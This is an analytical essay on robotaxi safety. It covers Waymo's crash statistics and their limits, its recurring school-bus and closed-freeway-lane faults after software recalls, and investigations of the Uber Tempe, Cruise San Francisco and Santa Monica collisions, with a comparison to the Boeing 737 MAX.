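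Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people in them to injure. In California, Waymo's cars have no passengers for about half their miles. Koopman expects robotaxis to harm a third as many occupants as ordinary taxis just from carrying fewer people, an average of half a person compared with one and a half in a taxi. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of the crashes of empty Waymo cars injured nobody, compared with 55% for occupied ones. But empty seats can't explain most of the difference from human drivers. An empty car is no less dangerous to pedestrians. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's rate of crashes with an airbag deployment was 82% lower than that of human drivers, the same reduction as for injury crashes.

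Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, objects that a company can't call its cars safe without disclosing how much human "babysitting" they receive. Waymo answered that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. That doesn't answer her objection, because an audit of procedures doesn't show how often the assistants prevent a crash. It makes no difference to a passenger or pedestrian whether software or staff prevented the crash, but the crash rate measures the two together. It therefore can't show how reliable the software is alone, or what would happen if Waymo had each assistant help more cars.

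Software updates can make old mileage misleading, so Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after major ones. Anyone can do this roughly by subtracting one release of Waymo's data from the next. Waymo's figures to the end of March 2026 imply 156 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, or 0.71 per million. The next three months added 27 in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million. Waymo's more recent software seems at least as good as older versions at avoiding injuries, although the three months may include several software versions and are far too short to draw conclusions about deaths.

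Beating the average driver's record is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that doing so does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo has used simulation to compare its software with an attentive, sober driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Finally, fewer crashes per mile may not mean fewer crashes overall if robotaxis add to traffic. If a robotaxi has 18% of the human injury-crash rate and drives half its miles empty, its rate for each mile with a passenger is about 36% of the human rate. It prevents injuries when it replaces a car trip but adds to them when it replaces a trip that would have added no driving, such as a bus ride.

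### Other operators

No similar calculation is possible for Waymo's competitors. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report their mileage or how much of it was driverless. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often the other companies' cars crash, because only Waymo volunteers these numbers.

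| Company | Reportable crashes, July 2021 to December 2024 | With no driver in the car | Driverless miles | Crashes per million driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 89 | 64 | 50 million | 1.28 |
| Cruise | 50 | 41 | No usable figure | Unknown |
| Zoox | 10 | Apparently none | No usable figure | Unknown |

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023. If its cars had driven 20 million miles without a driver, their 41 driverless crashes would be 2.1 per million miles, about half the human average in the IIHS study. If they had driven 5 million, the rate would be 8.2, about twice that average.

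Amazon's Zoox had ten reportable crashes, but a human supervisor was in the car in all or nearly all of them, so they are almost no evidence of how its cars drive alone. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper in January 2026 that there was too little data on Zoox's or Tesla's ride services to draw any conclusions. To calculate a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis, researchers would need the number of crashes and the miles driven, both with and without an employee supervising. Without those figures, neither Tesla nor its critics can use the number of crashes to show whether its robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

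Researchers can still compare the types of crash that each company has, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files federal reports. Side-on collisions, for example, made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. Cruise's cars may have been worse at intersections, or they may have been better at avoiding other types of crash, which would raise the share of side-on collisions without raising their number. Cruise also did most of its driverless driving in San Francisco, while Waymo did more than half of its driverless driving in Phoenix.

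### What crash rates miss

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars consistently handle the ordinary dangers of city streets. Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if the cars were unable to cope with events such as another driver running a red light. Liu, however, estimates that about 95% of the accidents and disengagements of autonomous vehicles happen in situations that are routine for people. Both can be right, because a fleet with no drunk or distracted drivers avoids most of the crashes that people cause, so its crash rate can be low even if its cars have a few faults that hardly any human driver has.

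Crash rates are a poor way to find faults that make cars break traffic laws, because most violations don't end in a crash. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses a few dozen times. If one such pass in 1,000 injured a child, fifty passes would add an expected 0.05 injury crashes to Waymo's total of 183. Even 5,000 passes would add five, well within the total's random variation of about 14. Waymo's cars could therefore repeat this mistake for years, and the company could still report 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

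Crash figures omit some of the harm that robotaxis do. Waymo counts a crash if another car runs into a Waymo car that has stopped in a traffic lane, but not if two other drivers swerve around the stopped car and hit each other, because nothing touched the Waymo car. It also does not count a delay to a fire engine.

Counting violations per encounter with a school bus would reveal a recurring fault much sooner than injury statistics would. Waymo's cars meet enough school buses that the company could notice a change in that rate within days of a software update.

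## Waymo failures that recurred after software fixes

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, and both faults returned after Waymo changed its software to remove them. In both cases, the most likely explanation is that the fault had several causes and the fix removed only some of them. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars break the law per school bus encountered, so outsiders have to piece the record together from recall filings, camera footage and investigators' reports.

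### The school bus recall

The software that Waymo later recalled dates from 20 August 2025, and the company deployed it widely in mid-September. On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring caught this, and the company told NHTSA in its recall filing that it was the first known case of the fault. The same month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the Atlanta station WXIA-TV broadcast video of a Waymo car going around a bus. NHTSA noted that this car briefly steered right to avoid the corner of the bus, then turned left across its front.

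Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating why its cars were passing school buses' extended stop arms more often. On 30 October the company decided on a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and it installed this on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. All 3,067 cars already had the update when Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the remedy can be new software. Waymo listed 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

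### Violations after the update

Austin's school district sent NHTSA a list of 19 incidents in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. Five happened after a letter of 5 November from Waymo, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence that the software fix failed, because some of the cars may not have had it yet. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* describes a violation on 1 December, which is better evidence because Waymo had finished the update two weeks earlier. The district had counted 20 incidents by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

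Waymo also spent a day collecting data with Austin's school buses, but the violations continued. The district asked the company more than once to stop operating during the hours children travel to and from school, and said in January that it was exploring legal action.

On 12 January, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus's signals were not active. The scene should have been easy to handle, since the NTSB's preliminary account describes daylight, clear weather and a dry road. The Waymo car, which was empty, was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers passed the bus before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past it. Two days later, the school district reported another incident, with a bus on a special-needs route.

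The assistant made the decisive error, but the NTSB has not explained why the software needed help with the signals in such good conditions. It has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the others in Austin.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked. The query (RQ26006) covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The total is redacted in the public version of the document. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026.

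### How much the November 2025 fix achieved

NHTSA's finding doesn't show that the fix had no effect, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. Suppose the agency identified 50 incidents, 20 before the update was complete and 30 after. The faulty software had been in wide use for about nine weeks, so the rate before the update was about 2.2 incidents a week. If the other 30 were spread over the roughly 36 school weeks between the update and November 2026, the rate fell to about 0.8 a week, a drop of more than 60%.

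If incidents stopped when Waymo says citations did, all 30 happened before March, in about 12 school weeks. That is 2.5 a week, slightly more than before the update. Fewer incidents since March would therefore make the November fix look less effective, and make it more likely that some later change solved the problem.

The total of 50 is invented. Waymo's fleet also grew over the same months, so its cars encountered more buses. School districts may have searched their camera footage more thoroughly after the Atlanta video aired on television, which would raise the number of reports even if the cars were improving.

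The absence of citations since March is still good evidence of improvement. If Waymo had kept getting even one every two weeks, it would have expected about 12 over the 24 or so school weeks to early November, and the chance of getting none would be about six in a million. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it, and Waymo is the only source for the claim that there were none. Waymo could also have avoided citations by sending fewer cars past schools in the mornings and afternoons rather than by improving its software.

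Waymo was well placed to find out quickly whether the November fix worked. If its cars met 3,000 school buses a week that autumn, 12 citations in seven weeks is about one per 1,750 encounters. At that volume, less than two weeks without a violation would have shown that the rate had fallen.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers at school buses

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the company gave no figure in its filing. The estimate of 42 million violations a year by human drivers doesn't provide a rate either.

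Stop-arm cameras have the same limitation, since they record drivers who pass the bus but not those who wait. On 12 January, five human drivers broke the same law as the Waymo car, but investigators looked at that bus because a Waymo car had passed it, and the NTSB does not report how many drivers stopped.

Waymo's claim that its cars outperform people at school buses is plausible but unproven. A school district could test it by comparing Waymo's share of traffic with its share of violations. If Waymo's cars made up one in 500 of the vehicles on Austin's bus routes at school times, but only one in 1,000 of the violations on camera, they would be breaking the law half as often as other vehicles. The cameras already provide Waymo's share of violations, and a traffic survey could provide its share of traffic.

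### Closed freeway lanes

The second fault appeared in Phoenix in April 2026, according to Waymo's June recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The remedy addressed both problems and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also enabled remote assistants to do more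 to help a car that had entered one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

Eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, according to the next recall filing, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had coned off on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

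| Dates in 2026 | Incursions | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving and improved its tracking of planned closures |
| 18 May, Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November, Burlingame | 3 | Stopped freeway driving nationwide, after California's ban |

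The day after the Burlingame incursions, another Waymo car tried to overtake police running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department stressed that the incursions had recurred after earlier restrictions and corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

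Waymo soon stopped using freeways anywhere in the country, and on 19 November it filed two recalls. The recall for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles. Some press reports give 3,871, which is the number from June. Waymo is still working on a remedy and is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events that led to the November recall. But with only 11 incursions, the collision risk could still be as high as about 24% per incursion, at 95% confidence. The DMV had good reason not to wait for more data, since workers and equipment were in the lanes. Waymo's low crash rates don't resolve this concern, because its published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

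### The officer who was hidden from view

The other November recall concerns manual traffic control, in which a police officer or other emergency worker directs vehicles by hand. It came after a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

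As with the school bus fault, the car obeyed an instruction to stop and then moved while the instruction was still in force. The causes seem to differ, with one fault arising from a prediction about which vehicles the car was blocking and the other from losing sight of a person. But fixing the first would have given engineers good reason to look for other situations in which a stopped car might set off too early. Waymo has not said whether they did so.

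### Why a fix may fail

Engineers may have too few examples of a type of failure to teach the software what those examples have in common. Before the June update, Waymo had 13 known incursions, all from two metropolitan areas. Waymo could simulate variations, but these would help only if they resembled the next real closure. A shortage of examples is a weaker explanation for the school bus violations, because Waymo's cars met thousands of buses a week, though they committed violations at few of them. The data-collection day in Austin could have helped the software recognise the lights and stop arms on local buses, but it would have done little for a car that recognised them and set off anyway.

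An incomplete diagnosis better explains the recurring school bus violations. Waymo traced the fault to a change in how its software predicted other road users' intentions, and it probably identified a real cause. But its engineers found that cause while studying an "increased" rate of violations, which implies that some had happened before. Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), although Claims Journal gives six. If any happened before the August release, that release can't have caused them. The January error by a remote assistant also had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed.

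The design of the fix still allowed that error. Waymo changed the software so that a car would no longer prioritize getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. This protects children only if the software registers the signals as active. When the assistant answered "No", that condition was not met, so the fix could have worked as designed on 12 January and the car would still have driven past the bus.

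Changing priorities can also fail because of how one behaviour interacts with another. Suppose a car estimates the cost of each manoeuvre and picks the cheapest. (This is a simplified model and not Waymo's actual software.) Staying behind a hazard in its own lane costs 10. Moving into the next lane costs

c × q

where q is the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, and c is the penalty for driving in a closed lane. If c is 10, the car moves over even when the software is 90% sure that the lane is closed, because 9 is less than 10. Engineers then raise c to 30. The cost of moving over rises to 27, and the car stays where it is.

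But if the cones are far apart and the software puts the probability of a closure at only 30%, the expected penalty for moving over is still just 9, and the car drives into the closure. Raising c to 50 would prevent this by increasing the expected penalty to 15. But the car would then stay out of an open lane whenever a stray cone raised the estimated probability of a closure above 20%, and it might stop behind a hazard in fast traffic. A higher penalty therefore can't make up for poor recognition without creating a new problem. Waymo's "and/or" suggests that the company was dealing with both weaknesses at once, so improving one might not have been enough.

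Koopman has also conjectured that end-to-end training may make it hard to correct a single behaviour, though this has not been shown to explain these incidents. In a modular program, an engineer can rewrite the rule for school buses without changing the rest. In a network whose parts are trained together, the same parameters affect many behaviours, so training that corrects one may disturb others. A few dozen new examples may also have little influence among millions of old ones.

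Waymo trains the main components of its current system together, so Koopman's conjecture could apply to it. The experiments on ReCogDrive are evidence against the conjecture, because retraining one part of that model greatly improved its reactions to obstacles and barely lowered its ordinary driving score. However, those experiments used about 23,500 edited scenes, far more than the failures Waymo has reported. Waymo also hasn't disclosed whether its fixes were new rules, new training or both, so nobody outside the company can test the conjecture.

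Finally, a later software release may undo a fix that worked. Waymo has released more software since November 2025. NHTSA is using its query to determine what caused the later incidents, and it will need to record which version each car was running.

Waymo's engineers could distinguish most of these explanations by replaying the original failures, and variations on them, in simulation:

| Explanation | What the replays would show |
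|---|---|
| Too few examples | The car handles the original scenes but fails in slightly different ones |
| Incomplete diagnosis | The car handles scenes with the known cause, while the new failures have other causes |
| Interaction with another behaviour | The car handles a closure or a bus alone but fails when something else competes for priority |
| Training that resists local correction | Each round of retraining that improves these scenes makes others worse |
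| A later release undid the fix | The version with the fix passes and a newer one fails |

The public evidence suggests that the failures around school buses recurred because Waymo's diagnosis was incomplete. The failures in closed lanes seem more likely to have come from poor recognition interacting with wrong priorities than from too few training examples, because the cars in Burlingame did much the same thing as those in May, in the same region, after Waymo had trained or reprogrammed its software to avoid it.

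### Capability, reliability or robustness

The original school bus fault began with one release and made the cars less reliable, meaning that they succeeded less often in the same kind of situation. The freeway fault seems to be a weakness that the software had for a long time and that became apparent once enough cars were using freeways. Waymo's June recall covers its fifth-generation driving system as far back as March 2022, so the company did not trace the problem to a recent update, and the November recall also includes the sixth generation.

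In Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs. This was a limit of capability if they never recognised signs of that type, or of robustness if they usually did but failed with an unusual layout or in the dark. The incursions seem to depend on local conditions, because 15 of the 24 happened on three days and random lapses would be more evenly spread. Cars running the same software probably met the same closures and made the same mistake, though a night with more construction than usual could also produce a cluster.

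The collision at the intersection is probably a robustness failure. The car could follow an officer's hand signals, but it stopped following them when it lost sight of the officer. This could also be a missing capability, the ability to remember an instruction from someone out of view. That description would be better if the cars always forgot such instructions, and engineers would then have to add a memory instead of improving detection.

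There is too little evidence to choose between explanations for the school bus violations after November 2025. The remote assistant's mistake explains one of them. Nobody has published how many of the others also involved an assistant, what the lighting and traffic conditions were, or whether the cars had stopped first.

The most useful missing figure for the freeways is how many times Waymo's cars handled closures correctly. If seven of ten cars that reached the Bay Area closures on 18 May drove in, the software could hardly handle such closures, but if it was seven of 700, the software succeeded 99% of the time. Waymo should be able to get this figure from its cars' recordings.

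Showing that a new fix works would be harder. If the fleet passed 100 closures a week, demonstrating a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take 30 weeks without an incursion, compared with a week or two for school buses. California will keep its ban until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, and KQED reports that the ban covers both testing and ordinary operation. Because Waymo's cars are off freeways everywhere else too, the company will have to gather much of its first evidence in simulation or on closed roads.

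## Accident and outage investigations

A recall notice is the responsible company's short account of a fault. After a serious accident, investigators can often find out much more, because a driverless car records what its sensors detected, how its software classified each object and which commands followed. They can use these records to trace a crash back to an assumption in the design.

### Uber, Tempe, 2018

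On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour with a human operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified her before the impact:

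| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
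| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it kept treating the woman as a new object with no known movement. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres sideways in half a second, so software that kept her positions would soon have had good evidence that she was crossing.

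Uber's designers had also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still use such a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

People crossing in the middle of a block were a familiar hazard to Uber, whose operators had reported meeting them and were trained to expect them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had ended in a collision with a pedestrian, the zero-failure bound would show only that such collisions happened less than once in about 17,000 trips.

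Uber's software first registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to wait one second before braking, without alerting the operator. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Braking could no longer do that, so the car sounded an alert and began planning a gentle slowdown.

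The speeds in the NTSB's table imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second delay began. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. If the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to act, the car would have hit her at roughly 14 miles per hour instead of 39.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. That left the operator to prevent a crash, but she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision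 among the contributing factors. I would put more weight on Uber's role, since people predictably become inattentive when they spend long periods watching a machine that usually works, and Uber had removed the other protections.

Uber later replayed the sensor data in a simulation with newer software, which classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The sensors had therefore collected enough information to avoid the crash. The older software lacked the capability to account for a person crossing there, and it was unreliable because its classifications kept changing.

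### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan driven by a human hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the causes of the crash. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and neither firm reviewed the company's wider safety practices. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged the two reports' timelines and drew harsher conclusions.

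Cruise's software decided how to respond to a collision based partly on where the impact occurred. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but to pull over after a side impact of this kind. It located the impact using the positions of nearby objects just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the car that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. The lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

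Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. Correcting either error would apparently have kept the car still. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The design relied on the software knowing where a person was after the car hit them.

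The car stopped early because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. It had not recognized the woman, although one of its cameras showed her legs throughout and the software briefly detected them without classifying them. Koopman notes that the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if it had not stopped early.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian in the first place. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if its software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. But Exponent's own figures suggest that it could have stopped in time. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 miles per hour and was about 23 metres short of where it struck her. With a half-second delay and moderate braking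 of 4 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in about 12 metres.

Exponent's conclusion is more convincing for a human driver, who would typically need two to three seconds just to react to such an unexpected hazard at night. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, however, the software had predicted paths for the two that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for collisions with the robotaxi itself.

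Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 driving systems, estimates that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without injuring a pedestrian. At the estimated rates, the chance of such a collision in that distance was 5% to 39%, so ordinary road testing would probably not have revealed the fault. At the same rates, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have one every two and a half weeks to six months.

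### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some for long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo says its software treats an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a remote assistant for confirmation. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit signals that day, but the requests came faster than the assistants could answer, and the delays added to the congestion.

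A small team can normally serve a large fleet because cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an assistant 1.5% of the time. On average, 45 cars need one at any moment, and if their needs are independent, the number will rarely exceed 65. The 70 or so assistants that Waymo had on duty in February 2026 could easily manage this. But if a power cut makes 500 cars request help at once, 430 of them have to wait. At 30 seconds per request, the last car waits about three and a half minutes, even if no further requests arrive. (The request rates are invented.)

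A power cut was a foreseeable test of this arrangement. In 2024, Koopman and Widen asked what would happen to robotaxis if a disaster cut the power to traffic signals. They were thinking of an earlier case in which a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and stranded a group of robotaxis on a street some distance away.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting it to a larger fleet. It also planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively. These changes should reduce the queues but also remove some human checks, so the cars will depend more on their software to assess each junction correctly.

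### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to NHTSA's initial description, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street outside a school at that hour.

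Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child. It also cited a peer-reviewed model in which an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour in the same situation. The human driver's car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy at impact, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

In this comparison, the human driver approaches at the same speed as the Waymo car, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly past a line of double-parked cars and a crossing guard. For a given braking force and distance, braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo car's braking reduced it by at least 17² − 6², or 253, so the same braking would have stopped the car before contact from any speed up to about 15.9 miles per hour (√253). The human driver's braking in Waymo's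 model reduced it by only 17² − 14², or 93, so that driver would have had to approach at no more than about 10 miles per hour to stop in time.

Both speeds are slightly too low, because a slower car travels less far before its brakes act. But they show that approaching little more than one mile per hour slower could have prevented the collision. Waymo's claim is good evidence that its software reacts faster than a person. But to answer NHTSA's question about caution, investigators need to know how fast careful drivers pass that school at drop-off time.

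Waymo said that after the collision the child got up and walked to the pavement, and that the car stayed stopped before moving to the side of the road. Cruise's car had also tried to pull over, but with a person underneath it. Pulling over is reasonable once everyone is clear of the car, so its safety depends on how the operator establishes that they are clear.

### A simple function on the Boeing 737 MAX

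Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. MCAS was much simpler than any driving system. It adjusted the tail to lower the nose when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air was too steep.

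The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it.

Boeing instead relied on the pilots to recognize an unwanted MCAS activation and counteract it within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the nose-down movement without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. On the real flights, that failure also set off several other warnings. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew of the first aircraft had to diagnose a function they had never heard of. The second crew knew about it and switched off the electric control of the tail, but could not move the tail back by hand at the speed they were flying.

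The case shows that even a simple autonomous function can fail dangerously if it relies on a wrong assumption. MCAS's three conditions have only eight combinations, but a tester who assumed that the sensor was right could check them all and still miss the problem. The danger came from the interaction between MCAS, a false reading and pilots dealing with several alarms, which fits Leveson's account of accidents better than one based on software complexity. Uber's rule about discarding earlier positions was also simple enough to state in one sentence. Complexity still matters, because a reviewer is more likely to spot a bad assumption among three conditions than among millions of learned parameters.

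After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act. Engineers could describe the new behaviour exactly and test it. It is much harder to be sure that a fix to a neural network has removed a fault.

### Koopman's requirements for remote assistance

All of these designs depended on a person at some point, whether in the vehicle or far away. Koopman argues that a robotaxi with remote assistance is safe only if it gets four things right:

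1. The car knows when to request help.
2. The assistant understands the scene.
3. The assistant has the time and the authority to resolve the problem.
4. Dangerous mistakes by assistants are rare.

Cruise's car did not recognize that it needed help. It recorded a definite side impact and moved without waiting for approval. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, where they most need help. Uber's software had the same weakness, since it warned its operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The Waymo cars in the power cut did request help, but so many asked at once that the assistants couldn't keep up.

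Cruise's remote staff seem to have understood the scene better than the software did. One reported seeing the woman on the car's hood and hearing bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Cruise did not interview them until more than a week later. Its engineers worked out for themselves, at 3:45 the next morning, that the car had dragged her. Koopman points out that a remote assistant may need to review what happened before the car asked for help, as well as the live video, for example to check whether something is under the tyres.

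He estimates that building up that understanding can take tens of seconds. Cruise's car waited one-twentieth of a second before moving, and the company's staff connected after it had started moving. In Santa Monica, no remote assistant could have helped once the child ran out. During the power cut, remote assistants could authorize a car to proceed, but each car had to wait its turn.

The remote assistant's error in the Austin school bus case is the clearest failure of the fourth requirement. Public accounts of the crashes and the power cut don't mention a wrong answer from a remote assistant, but the cases of the Tempe operator and the 737 MAX pilots show that it is risky to assume people will respond quickly and correctly.

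The requirements are a useful checklist, but Koopman goes too far when he says that every robotaxi incident in the news is "in a very real sense" a failure of one of them. In Santa Monica, the relevant decision was how fast to pass the parked cars, which the software should be able to decide without help. Remote assistance is most useful when a car can wait safely, and it can't replace cautious driving or fast braking.

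Koopman also argues that Cruise's car should not have moved again without at least a remote operator's approval. Requiring this after injury crashes would add little work for operators. At Waymo's recent rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would generate about three such requests a week, whereas unlit traffic signals can generate thousands of requests in a day. Human confirmation therefore makes most sense where requests are rare and a mistake could do serious harm, although a car waiting in a dangerous place may need an answer quickly.

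### Cummings on where human error goes

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, writes that it is misleading to say human error causes 94% of crashes, as advocates of driverless cars often do when they argue that removing the driver should remove most crashes. NHTSA had described the driver's error as the last event in a chain of causes, which could also include bad lighting or poor road design. Cummings argues that automation moves human error from the end of this chain to the beginning, where people write the software. These latent errors stay hidden until the right conditions arise, and she considers them far harder to mitigate.

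One of her examples is a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Its software used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to predict where the rear would be, and rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. Koopman and Widen describe the crash slightly differently, saying the software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back.

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco fit her argument well if "coding" includes design decisions. Uber deliberately programmed its cars to delay braking in order to reduce false alarms. Such a choice affects every car that runs the software, whereas a distracted driver usually endangers only the people near one car.

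But a company can also correct a design error across its whole fleet, although such corrections can fail, as they did with the school bus violations. Cummings's argument doesn't imply that driverless cars crash more often than human drivers, because developers could introduce new errors and still remove a larger number of drivers' errors, as Waymo's injury record suggests.

Cummings is right that people still contribute to crashes after the driver is removed, but "moves" is too strong a word for what happens to human error. In the Tempe crash, Uber's design errors added to the operator's inattention, and remote assistants still make mistakes while the cars are on the road. Removing the driver gives more people a part in causing a crash, including designers, map makers and remote assistants.

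### Missing denominators

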